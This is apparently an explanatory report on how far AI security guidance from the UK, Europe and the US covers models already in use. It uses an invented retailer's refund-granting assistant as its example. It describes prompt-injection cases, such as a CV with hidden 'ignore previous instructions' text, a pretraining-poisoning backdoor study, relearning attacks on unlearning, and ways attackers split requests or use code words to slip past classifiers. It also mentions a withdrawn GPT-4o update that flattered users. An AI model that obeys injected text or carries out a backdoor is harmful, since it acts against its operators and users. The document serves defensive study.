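# Whether AI security guidance should cover models already deployed

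## What is a deployed AI model, and who can change it?

A deployed AI model is a trained model in practical use, such as one that answers a shop's customers or checks a bank's payments for fraud. Such models interest attackers, and governments have begun to publish advice on protecting them. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which covers a system from design through maintenance and was backed by agencies in 16 other countries. Many systems were already running when the guidelines came out, and whether such advice can help them depends a good deal on who, if anyone, can still change a model once it is in use.

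### Model, weights and system

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are webs of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these strengths, which are numbers called weights, until the outputs improve, so programmers do not write the model's behaviour rule by rule. The weights determine what the trained model does, and they fit in a file that anyone who has it can copy. They do not change until somebody trains the model further, so a weakness in a model from 2023 is still there in 2026 unless someone has fixed it.

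People rarely use an AI model on its own. They usually use an AI system, which is a model together with the software, data, prompts and permissions around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Many systems also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The distinction matters for security because the parts can be changed separately. A company that cannot retrain a model may still be able to tighten the filter or remove the model's access to a database.

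Bengio and colleagues also distinguish deployment from release, two terms people often use interchangeably. Deployment makes a system available for real use, with its tools and interface. Release makes the model itself available to others, either as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Other organisations may keep deploying a model for years after its developer releases it.

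### Developers and operators

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) groups organisations by what they do. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator, or operator for short, embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure. A company that builds a model and then runs it in-house is both.

In an invented example, a furniture retailer puts a customer-service assistant on its website in September 2023. A small software firm built it from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run) that a large AI company had released that summer. The firm fine-tuned the model, training it further on two years of the retailer's support conversations. It also wrote a system prompt, a page of standing instructions that confines the assistant to furniture and sets a polite tone. The retailer runs the assistant on its own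 servers. The assistant reads customers' messages and attachments, looks up their orders, and can grant refunds of up to £50 without staff approval. In December 2026 it is still running, but the software firm's contract ended in 2024, and the AI company has moved on to newer models and no longer works on this one.

Under the UK code, the AI company is a developer, and so is the software firm, because the definition includes businesses that adapt a model. The firm may also have been an operator during its contract, since the definition of an operator includes businesses that deploy a system for someone else under contract. The retailer is an operator, and it would also be a developer if its own engineers had done the fine-tuning.

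### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse two kinds of attack that come up constantly in discussions of language models. Willison (2024), who writes a blog about software, complained of repeatedly seeing one name used for the other.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to write insulting verse about real people. The model refuses when a user asks for some, but it writes the insulting verse when the user asks for a comic play in which a drunken poet recites a few lines about the mayor.

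In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by NCSC technical director David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, and the applicant gets the interview. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. For this reason, David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

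For the furniture retailer, a jailbreak might mean an embarrassing screenshot. Prompt injection is the more expensive risk, because a line of white text in an emailed receipt could lead the assistant to grant a refund that nobody at the company approved. Each permission the retailer adds increases the damage such an attack can do. An attacker may also corrupt the data a model learns from, or reconstruct a model's abilities by sending it many queries.

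### Four ways to deploy a model

When someone finds a weakness of this kind, what happens next depends on where the model runs and who holds the copy.

| How the model is deployed | Who can see how people use it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off | Who can notify users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer | The developer, for its account holders; businesses that build on the model, for their own customers |
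| Run by an operator from downloaded weights | The operator | The operator; the developer can only offer a new version | The operator, for its own copy | The operator; the developer may not know who runs the model |
| Adapted into a derivative model | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone who holds a copy, for that copy | Each operator separately; nobody for all copies | Each supplier, as far as it knows its own customers |
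| Embedded in a device or product | The manufacturer, if the device reports back | The manufacturer, if it built in a way to send updates | The owner; sometimes the manufacturer, over the internet | The manufacturer, through the device or a list of registered owners |

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The host has many ways to control the model and its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several, including watching for unusual activity, limiting how many requests a user may send, updating the safeguards, revoking a user's access and discontinuing the model. The host can also restore an earlier version. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version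 after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

This control limits what everyone else can know about the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text, and that may contain one language model or several, with other processing before and after. A business that builds on such a service cannot inspect what it depends on, and may learn of a change only if the host announces it. Some hosts let customers fine-tune their own version, but that version stays on the host's servers and under the host's control.

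Once people download a model, its developer can no longer control their copies. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, existing copies would still work. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer also has no central point from which to monitor what people do with the model. The developer has only indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models on its own servers or what it finds by inspecting modified versions that people post publicly.

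Whoever runs a copy of a downloaded model controls that copy. The furniture retailer can log every conversation with its assistant, restrict what the assistant may do, or turn it off. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers has much the same powers over its copy as OpenAI has over GPT-4o. The retailer probably lacks the expertise to use these powers well, and it certainly lacks some of the materials. Developers of open-weight models mostly publish the weights without the training data or the training code. The retailer is already close to the position described in *Project Greenhouse* (2026), in which an organisation can keep running an old model and train it further but cannot rebuild it on a different mix of data, and may reach a "dead end" if the original developer stops releasing suitable successors.

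The retailer's assistant is also a derivative model, made by modifying another model, usually through fine-tuning. People also merge models, remove their safety training, or store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and then distribute the results. They can do all this without the original developer's consent or knowledge. A derivative can inherit its parent's weaknesses, but it does not receive later repairs to the parent. If the AI company published a corrected version of its 2023 model, somebody would have to fine-tune that version on the support conversations before the retailer benefited, and the firm that did the original fine-tuning has left. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many developers in several countries. Any of them can introduce a hidden fault, and it is then difficult to establish who is responsible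 for the harm. Researchers are working on fingerprints that would let a developer recognise models derived from its own, though these are harder to preserve once outsiders can alter the weights.

The manufacturer of a device, such as a security camera or a car's voice control, determines how easily the model embedded in it can be changed. NCSC and CISA ask providers to include automated updates by default in every product. If the manufacturer did so and still supports the product, an embedded model is nearly as easy to change as a hosted one. Otherwise, the owner may only be able to keep the device as it is or unplug it.

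These categories describe copies of a model, so one model can fall into all four. A developer may offer a model on its website and publish the weights the same day. Others may make derivatives within a month, and a manufacturer may put one in a product within a year. A flaw in the original model would then be easy to correct for some users and practically impossible for others.

Notification has the same problem. The UK government asks developers to tell operators about security updates and threats they cannot resolve, and asks operators to pass this information on to users. This works when each party knows the next one in the chain, but the AI company has no reason to know that the furniture retailer exists.

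### What "covering deployment" can mean

The NCSC and CISA guidelines are lifecycle guidance, which is advice arranged by the stages of a system's life. They cover four stages: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The UK code adds a fifth, end of life, and notes that international frameworks do not agree on what the stages are. Both documents follow the principle of "secure by design", under which whoever makes a product builds in protection from the start and takes responsibility for its customers' security. The reasoning is partly about cost, since NCSC and CISA say that investing in security throughout the lifecycle "will prevent costly redesigns later". The owner of a system deployed without that investment has already missed the saving and is left with the costly redesign.

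CISA says the guidelines apply to all types of AI systems, not just the most advanced models, so they cover an old fraud filter as well as a chatbot. They are addressed to "providers", a term that includes any organisation that has an AI system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name. The furniture retailer did this, so it is a provider to its customers. It is also a user of the AI company's model, and the guidelines describe such users as usually unable to see or understand the risks they take on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, says the guidelines are not binding.

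The guidelines have a chapter on deployment, but advice on "deployed systems" can mean two things. It can mean advice on the deployment stage of a system that a team is building now, such as what to test before launch and what to tell users, or advice for a system that was deployed before the advice existed. Suppose the retailer's head of technology reads the guidelines in December 2023, three months after the assistant went live. She can act on some of the advice within the week, such as keeping a record of what people type into the system. Other parts concern decisions the retailer has already made, such as which model to choose and how much to scrutinize its supplier. A chapter on deployment may not include advice on whether she should revisit those decisions, or on what to do if she can't.

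An existing system is an AI system that was in use, or a model that was released, before the guidance or rule in question took effect. Whether a system counts as existing therefore depends on which guidance is being applied. An assistant that went live in March 2024 was new under the NCSC and CISA guidelines but already existed when the UK code appeared in January 2025. A system can also be partly new. A second retailer that downloads the same 2023 model in 2026 is deploying a new system and should follow current guidance from the first day, but the model's weights are three years old and have whatever weaknesses they had when the AI company released them.

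The question is whether governments should extend their AI security guidance to systems already in use, and models already released, when the guidance appeared. It concerns protecting those systems against attack, and includes misuse by a model's own users only where one policy choice settles both issues. Anyone who answers yes must also say what governments could reasonably ask of a developer that cannot access the copies of a model it has released, and of an operator that can access its own copy but cannot rebuild the model.

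## What does current security guidance ask of AI systems already in use?

Although the main British, European and American documents begin with a system's design, none of them exempts existing systems. Some of their provisions apply to the furniture retailer's 2023 assistant exactly as they would to a new one. Others concern a decision the retailer made long ago, or a developer that has since left, and none of the documents includes a procedure for an organisation that is starting late.

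### The 2023 guidelines

The NCSC and CISA guidance mostly describes a provider that already does everything right, in sentences beginning with "you" (for example, you know where your assets are, and you log the prompts that users send). The retailer can compare itself with this description at any time, but the guidance offers less help with fixing any shortfalls.

The chapter on operation and maintenance is one page long, compared with three for design. Two of its four parts cover monitoring. Providers should measure the system's outputs to notice sudden or gradual changes that affect security, and log its inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can investigate attacks. The retailer could begin both this week. A third part covers updates. Providers should automate updates and test major ones as if they were new versions, because changing the data, model or prompts can change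 how the system behaves. They should also help customers evaluate major updates, for example by offering a preview. The last part is about sharing lessons with other organisations and letting outside researchers report flaws.

This chapter does not cover systems that will receive no more updates. The closest guidance is in the introduction, where NCSC and CISA say that a provider that cannot mitigate a risk is responsible for telling users further down the supply chain what risks they are accepting and how to use the component securely. This helps the retailer only if the AI company still issues advice about a model it no longer works on.

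Some of the more useful passages are in the chapters on design and development, where the owner of a finished system might not look. In the design chapter, NCSC and CISA ask providers to reassess their choice of model regularly as security research advances. Under this guidance, the retailer's head of technology, who wondered in December 2023 whether to revisit that choice, should do so. In the development chapter, the agencies ask providers to monitor their suppliers throughout a system's life and to be ready to switch a mission-critical system to an alternative if a supplier's security falls short.

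The passage on technical debt comes closest to describing the retailer's position. Technical debt builds up when engineers take shortcuts that save time now but cause problems later. NCSC and CISA expect AI systems to have a lot of it, because teams build them quickly and the field lacks well-established protocols. They ask providers to track the debt throughout a system's life, preferably from the start. They don't explain how an organisation that discovers three years of it should decide what to fix first, and the passage's one reference to decommissioning concerns risks to "future similar systems".

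### The UK Code of Practice

The British government's 2025 Code has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so an organisation has to meet the requirements only if it wants to say that it follows the Code.

The UK government says that the Code is "focused on AI systems", including generative AI, and excludes systems that academics build only for research and will not deploy. Its scope statement gives no start date, so a system from 2023 is in scope on the same terms as one from 2026.

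The provisions differ a good deal in when they apply. Provision 5.1 applies at all times. It says that developers, operators and data custodians (whoever controls the data a system uses) "shall maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including the connections between them. An organisation can draw up this inventory at any point in a system's life. For an old system, it is probably the most valuable first step, because the retailer cannot restrict a refund permission it has forgotten about.

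Provision 7.3, numbered 7.4 in the government's account of the consultation, is harder to interpret. Developers and operators "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". This most naturally means a check before adoption, so a second retailer that downloads the 2023 model in 2026 should test it again rather than rely on results from three years ago. It could also cover the first retailer, which intends to use the model next month and so should repeat the tests too. The wording allows either reading, and the provision sets no interval for retesting a model already in service. Provision 7.2 is similarly ambiguous, because operators that "choose to use" a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, but it is unclear whether keeping a model counts as choosing it.

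Principle 11 of the Code covers updates. Under provision 11.1, developers supply security updates "where possible" and notify operators, who deliver them to users. Provision 11.1.1 requires developers to have "mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate security risks", particularly where they cannot provide updates. This is the best evidence against the charge that the Code neglects existing systems, because it shows that the government foresaw systems that could not be updated and required developers to plan for them.

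However, the requirement applies only to developers. The retailer is an operator, and its duty under Principle 11 is to deliver any updates the developers send, but they send none. Its obligations therefore come mainly from provision 3.1.3, under which operators apply controls to the risks they have identified, taking account of cost and how much risk they will accept. Provision 11.1.1 would apply directly to the retailer only if its own engineers had done the fine-tuning.

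In the government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos recommends compensating controls when no update is available. These are protections placed around a flawed component that cannot be repaired. For an outdated chatbot tied to an old customer database, he suggests limiting how many requests each user can send and keeping more detailed logs. For an old fraud-detection model on a platform that the company cannot upgrade, he suggests isolating it from other critical systems and adding software that detects intruders. He also says suppliers of an open-weight model should advise customers stuck on an old version to run it in a sandbox, an environment with little access to anything else.

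These examples show that the government's advisers had existing systems in mind, but the examples only partly fit the retailer's case. In each, the obstacle is old software around the model or incompatibility with that software. The retailer worries mainly that the model itself may follow an instruction hidden in a customer's receipt. A limit on requests does little against an attack that needs only one message, and better logs would reveal the fraudulent refund only after the assistant had paid it. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, which is closer to what the retailer needs, a company turns off its chatbot's ability to send email after an attacker has abused it through prompt injection.

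Principle 12, on monitoring, applies about as well to old systems as to new ones. Operators must log what the system and its users do. They should also analyse the logs for signs of an attack and track the system's performance to detect changes. Only the logging is required, so an operator can meet the mandatory part of the principle without ever reading its logs.

Under Principle 13, an organisation that decides to decommission a model or system has to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The principle contains no criteria for making that decision, so the retailer could run its assistant until 2035 without breaching it.

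### How the consultation shaped the Code

The UK government consulted on a draft with 12 principles between May and August 2024. According to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), it received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations, including trade bodies that spoke for many members. Of the 101 respondents who answered the question about the principle on updates, 89% supported including it and 5% opposed it. Support across the 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

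These figures show broad agreement, among people interested enough to respond, that security updates belong in a code of practice. They are weaker evidence about existing systems, because a developer can easily support a principle on updates, but updating a model it released three years ago may be expensive or impossible, and the question did not cover that. None of the consultation questions the government reports dealt with systems already in use, and it does not list the subject among the themes of the written comments. However, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that "all new and existing technologies" must be safely developed and deployed.

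After the consultation, the government shortened the principle on updates and reworded 11.1.1 to clarify what developers should do when they cannot provide an update. It also added end of life as a thirteenth principle. Some respondents had asked for this, though fewer than 15% of those who answered the question about what was missing. The government also wanted to align the Code with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of the AI lifecycle, in which end of life can be a stage. Unlike the other 12 principles, Principle 13 has no approval figure, because it was not in the draft.

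### The European standard

The government wrote the Code partly as a basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a first version of that standard as a technical specification in April 2025 and the full European standard in December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the same 13 principles as the Code and nearly the same wording in its provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any standards that conflict with it.

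ETSI extended the UK Code's definition of an operator to organisations responsible for a system's "ongoing maintenance", which helps with existing systems. Suppose the retailer hires a new contractor in 2026 to maintain the assistant. Under the UK Code, the contractor might have argued that the operator's duties belonged to somebody else because it did not build or deploy the assistant. Under the European standard, it is clearly an operator.

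ETSI also refers to a companion specification on how to assess a system against the standard. The standard has no separate provisions for older systems, so an assessor would have to apply the same ones to a system from 2023 as to a new one.

### Advice from US agencies

The American document that best fits the retailer is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency produced with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries. It expands on the last two chapters of the 2023 guidelines and is for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. The retailer does this, but a furniture shop is probably not one of the "high-threat, high-value environments" the agencies mainly had in mind. The document does not cover businesses that only use an AI system deployed by others.

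Much of the advice applies to both new and existing systems. Operators should restrict access to the model weights, collect logs, set up alerts, and be able to cut all incoming connections to the model in an emergency. The NSA also tells organisations to expect to update their AI systems as researchers discover new weaknesses.

The advice is weaker on testing a model that has not changed. Under a heading about validation "before and during use", most of the steps apply before deployment or after a modification. The main step for a model in use is continuous scanning for signs of tampering. Such a scan would miss any weakness in the retailer's model that was already in the weights when the software firm delivered them in 2023, because they have not been altered since. The agencies also recommend being able to return quickly to the "last known good state". That works after a bad update or a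 break-in, but not if the model was vulnerable from the day of its release, because there is no earlier safe version to restore.

The NSA also advises operators to get a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, from the system's main developer. The retailer could have required this in its 2023 contract with the software firm, but in 2026 it has no contract with the firm.

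The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has two relevant projects under way. The first adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST renamed the project's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans an overlay, or tailored selection of controls, for each of five uses, including adapting and using a generative model, as the retailer did. As of 20 October 2026, the page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, such as fraud detection, but no full public draft of any overlay.

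The other project applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote a preliminary draft, which was open for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. NIST divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first covers protecting something like the retailer's assistant. Officials held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, including one on how usable it was. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", and Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*, still listed the document as a draft in August.

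### Applying the Code to the 2023 assistant

The retailer could reasonably want a short procedure for organisations that already have a running system but missed the earlier stages. It would cover what to check first, which missed steps to make up, which to skip, and how long the work should take. The 2023 guidelines, the UK Code, the European standard and the NSA's advice contain no such procedure. They also set no date by which a system already in use should comply, though the US government later set one for its own agencies.

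The order of the Code doesn't help either, because it follows the course of a new project. Staff training is Principle 1, the inventory is in Principle 5 and monitoring is Principle 12. Sotiropoulos points out that some principles matter in more than one phase, but his guide goes through the provisions in the same order. The retailer would do better to start with the inventory, then reduce the assistant's permissions and turn on logging, but it would have to work out that order for itself.

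The table below shows how 13 of the Code's provisions apply to the assistant as it stands in December 2026. It assumes that the software firm handed over the model file and the system prompt but no design notes or test results, and that the retailer has kept no logs.

| Provision | What the retailer can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6: limit the system's permissions | Lower the £50 refund limit, or require staff approval for every refund | Can be done now |
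| 5.1: keep an inventory | List the model, prompt, data, servers and connections to other systems | Can be done now |
| 6.5: plan for incidents and recovery | Write and rehearse a plan, including how to switch the assistant off | Can be done now |
| 12.1: log system and user actions | Start logging | Can be done now |
| 13.2: delete data securely on retirement | Delete its own copy and settings when it retires the assistant | Can be done now |
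| 7.2: justify using a poorly documented model | Record why it is keeping the model; the reasons for choosing it are a matter of memory | Can be done in part |
| 7.3: re-run evaluations | Test the assistant as it is, with no earlier results for comparison | Can be done in part |
| 11.1: deliver security updates | Update the surrounding software; nobody supplies updates to the model | Can be done in part |
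| 11.1.1: plan for systems without updates | Add its own compensating controls, without help from the developers | Can be done in part |
| 12.4: monitor for changes over time | Detect changes from now on, but not since 2023 | Can be done in part |
| 8.1: keep an audit trail of the design | Describe the present system, but not how or why the firm built it that way | Depends on records never made |
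| 8.2: document public training data | Nothing, unless the AI company kept a record and will share it | Depends on records never made |
| 9.3: obtain the developer's test findings | Nothing, as the software firm left none | Depends on records never made |

The provisions in the first group mostly limit the damage an attack can do. The retailer can carry them out without knowing how the model was developed, and it could finish several within days. Lowering the refund limit, for example, would reduce losses from prompt injection even if the assistant still follows hidden instructions.

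The missing records matter most when somebody discovers a problem with the training data. The UK government warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to record at least where public data came from, such as the address of each web page, and when they collected it, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against their own datasets. Suppose researchers announce in 2027 that attackers planted false text on a popular furniture forum in 2022. A developer with good records could look up whether its model was trained on those pages, but the retailer has no way to recover that information.

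Some records are still worth making late. NCSC and CISA ask developers to publish a cryptographic hash of a model as soon as training ends. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The retailer can calculate a hash of its own copy today, which would reveal any later tampering. It would not show whether the copy was sound when it arrived unless the AI company had published a hash in 2023 for comparison.

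### Criticisms of the Code

Some respondents to the consultation wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. It declined, citing the 80% of respondents who supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard. The objection to a voluntary code is especially strong for existing systems, because such a code depends heavily on customers putting pressure on suppliers. Provision 2.7 of the UK Code says that organisations working with an outside supplier should make sure the supplier follows the Code. A customer choosing a new system can reject a supplier that doesn't, but the retailer chose its system in 2023, before the Code existed, and no longer has a supplier to press. Making the Code mandatory would solve only part of this problem. A law could make the retailer keep logs, but it could not make a software firm that is gone produce test results that never existed.

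Respondents also complained that the Code was vague. Of 107 respondents, 45% said it gave enough detail to improve security and 32% said it did not. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. The UK government responded by commissioning Sotiropoulos's guide. To avoid being too prescriptive, it chose not to add detailed sub-provisions to the Code and removed specific time periods from the staff training provisions. Sotiropoulos defines "regularly" as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

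This flexibility is tolerable for a new system, because the launch date forces someone to set a deadline for the work. The operator of an existing system has no such date, so it can keep putting off the first inventory or the first round of tests until next quarter and still believe that it is following the Code.

Of 65 organisations that answered a consultation question about the impact of the requirements, 62% expected financial or other effects. Very few supplied figures, so the consultation provides no basis for comparing the cost of securing a new system with the cost of securing one already in use. The government argued that good security costs less than a successful attack, which may well be true for an assistant that can pay refunds but is less obvious for one that only gives opening hours.

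The documents are also weak on misconfiguration, meaning insecure settings in otherwise sound software. NCSC and CISA want the most secure setting to be the default, and the NSA has a section on securing the configuration of the environment in which a model runs. But the checks tend to depend on something changing. Provision 3.1.1 of the UK Code requires an organisation to reassess threats when it introduces or updates a setting, and the NSA advises operators to watch for unauthorised changes to a model's configuration. If the software firm gave the assistant access to every customer's order history in 2023, when it needed only the current customer's, neither check would catch the mistake. The firm was authorised to choose that setting, and nobody has changed it since. The retailer would find the mistake only by reviewing the assistant's permissions from scratch. Provision 2.6 gives the retailer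 grounds for that review but does not say when to do it.

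## Can a flaw in a deployed model be repaired?

How hard a flaw is to repair depends on whether it is in the software that runs the model, the application around it, or the weights. Programmers can patch the software and the application in the ordinary way. If a retailer finds that its assistant can read every customer's order history, for example, an engineer can correct the setting in an afternoon. Flaws in the weights are much harder to repair because nobody has a dependable method for removing them, so developers and operators usually reduce the harm they can do or replace the model.

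### Why weights are different

Serving software loads a model's weights into memory, passes requests to the model and returns its outputs. Suppose a memory bug in this software allows a specially constructed request to crash the server. The publisher fixes the code and releases a new version, which the operator installs. The weights stay the same, and the model answers questions exactly as before.

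The application is the code and settings that connect the model to customers, databases and payments. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied applications built on "System One" models, which were introduced in September 2026 and return a decision and a probability instead of free text. The study matched vulnerability reports from public code repositories to 135 entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Some applications sent private data to the model's provider by mistake. Others went ahead with an action when the model's check had failed, or accepted the model's verdict where a person was supposed to approve. A programmer can fix all of these flaws by rewriting code.

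Li and colleagues included only reports of a concrete weakness in code, so their study cannot show how common flaws in weights are. They found that developers leave some patchable flaws in place. Some developers accepted the remaining risk or put off stricter checks because the checks would have interfered with the application's purpose.

Suppose the assistant grants refunds because of instructions hidden in customers' receipts. An engineer can find and change the line of code that enforces the £50 limit, but no such line makes the assistant follow instructions in a receipt. That behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and the assistant uses the same weights to follow the retailer's instructions.

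Changing the weights can therefore alter behaviour unrelated to the flaw. If the retailer trains its assistant to ignore requests in attachments, the assistant may start ignoring customers who attach a letter of complaint. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had a similar unwanted effect. It is also hard to check that a repair has worked. A programmer can read the lines that a patch changes, but an engineer who has changed a billion weights can only test the model on a sample of inputs and hope that it behaves similarly on the rest.

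### Further training

The most direct repair is to train the model further on examples of the behaviour it should have had. The developer of a hosted model can do this for all its users at once, and anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can do it for that copy. Further training costs far less than training a new model, but it still takes computing time, suitable examples and a full round of testing afterwards.

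This repair depends on knowing what to correct. An attacker who can get text into a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The developer cannot write corrective examples for a trigger nobody has noticed, though it might hope that ordinary later training would gradually remove the behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training on clean data removes a planted behaviour. They trained language models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. The poisoned text was meant to teach the models to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. The researchers then gave every model three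 further rounds of training on clean data, as a developer would, to turn it into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of folder name that could appear in an innocent user's own request. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

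| Stage of clean training (largest model) | Folder-name trigger | Odd-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| After example conversations and tasks | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| After training on preferred answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| After practice on command-line tasks | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. The attack rarely worked before clean training began, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The first round of clean training taught it that format, and the backdoor started working.

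Larger models were more vulnerable. With the folder-name trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training text. The odd-string trigger then worked on 1.4% of requests in the largest model, though they trained only one model with that amount of poison.

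Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. When the researchers removed the trigger from the test requests, the poisoned models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

These results have limits. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and counting a test as a success if any of 32 attempts works gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the poison, since documents that stated the harmful rule as a fact produced the 92.7% result, while imitation conversations that only demonstrated it produced 3.2%. Most importantly, the clean training was ordinary training, not an attempt to remove a known backdoor. A developer that had discovered the trigger could train against it directly and might do much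 better.

But the retailer is unlikely to discover a trigger, and it should not assume that the software firm's fine-tuning in 2023 removed anything harmful. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that attackers planted through fine-tuning data and that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. It also lists an attack in which someone tampers with a model before release and the backdoor appears only once a customer fine-tunes the model.

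### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of particular data without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first developed it so that companies could honour people's requests to be forgotten. In one common approach, engineers train the model to do worse on the unwanted material while also training it on other material to preserve its other abilities. Anyone who has the weights and examples of the unwanted material can attempt this. If that material overlaps with useful knowledge, the model may lose some of the useful knowledge too.

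The main difficulty with unlearning is that the removed material often comes back. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the model on a small part of that material and recovers much of the rest. If unlearning had erased a set of 1,000 facts, teaching the model 50 of them should not help it with the other 950. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that such attacks achieved recovery rates above 88% against the unlearning methods of the time. The knowledge was still in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach. Jailbreaks can sometimes recover unlearned material too, without changing the weights.

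The 88% figure is two years old, and researchers have been working on more robust methods since then. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, still treats relearning as a central weakness of the field.

How much this matters depends on who wants to recover the removed material. If a developer publishes an open-weight model after making it unlearn something dangerous, any user can run a relearning attack on it. The developer of a hosted model can prevent this by not letting customers fine-tune the model, though jailbreaks remain a risk. The retailer has no reason to attack its own assistant, so even a shallow form of unlearning could be useful to it, but it would have to know what to remove.

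### Filters

A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller model that reads the main model's inputs, its outputs or both, and blocks whatever it rates as too likely to be harmful. It does not change the main model's weights, so it cannot damage that model's other abilities. A host can add one for every user at once, and the retailer can add one to its own assistant. A filter does not stop someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it, because that person can run the model without one.

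Filters use computing time and refuse some harmless requests. These refusals can be a serious problem even when a filter is accurate. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks and wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests. If a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, the filter stops 990 attacks and lets 10 through. It also refuses 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests. About five out of six refusals are mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common than attacks.

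The 10 attacks that get through may be the bigger worry if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), so a host also needs to detect repeated attempts and block the account.

Real filters have improved quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 version refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation. Attackers learned to exploit its separate checks on inputs and outputs. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model answer in riddles or code words that made sense only when read with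 the question.

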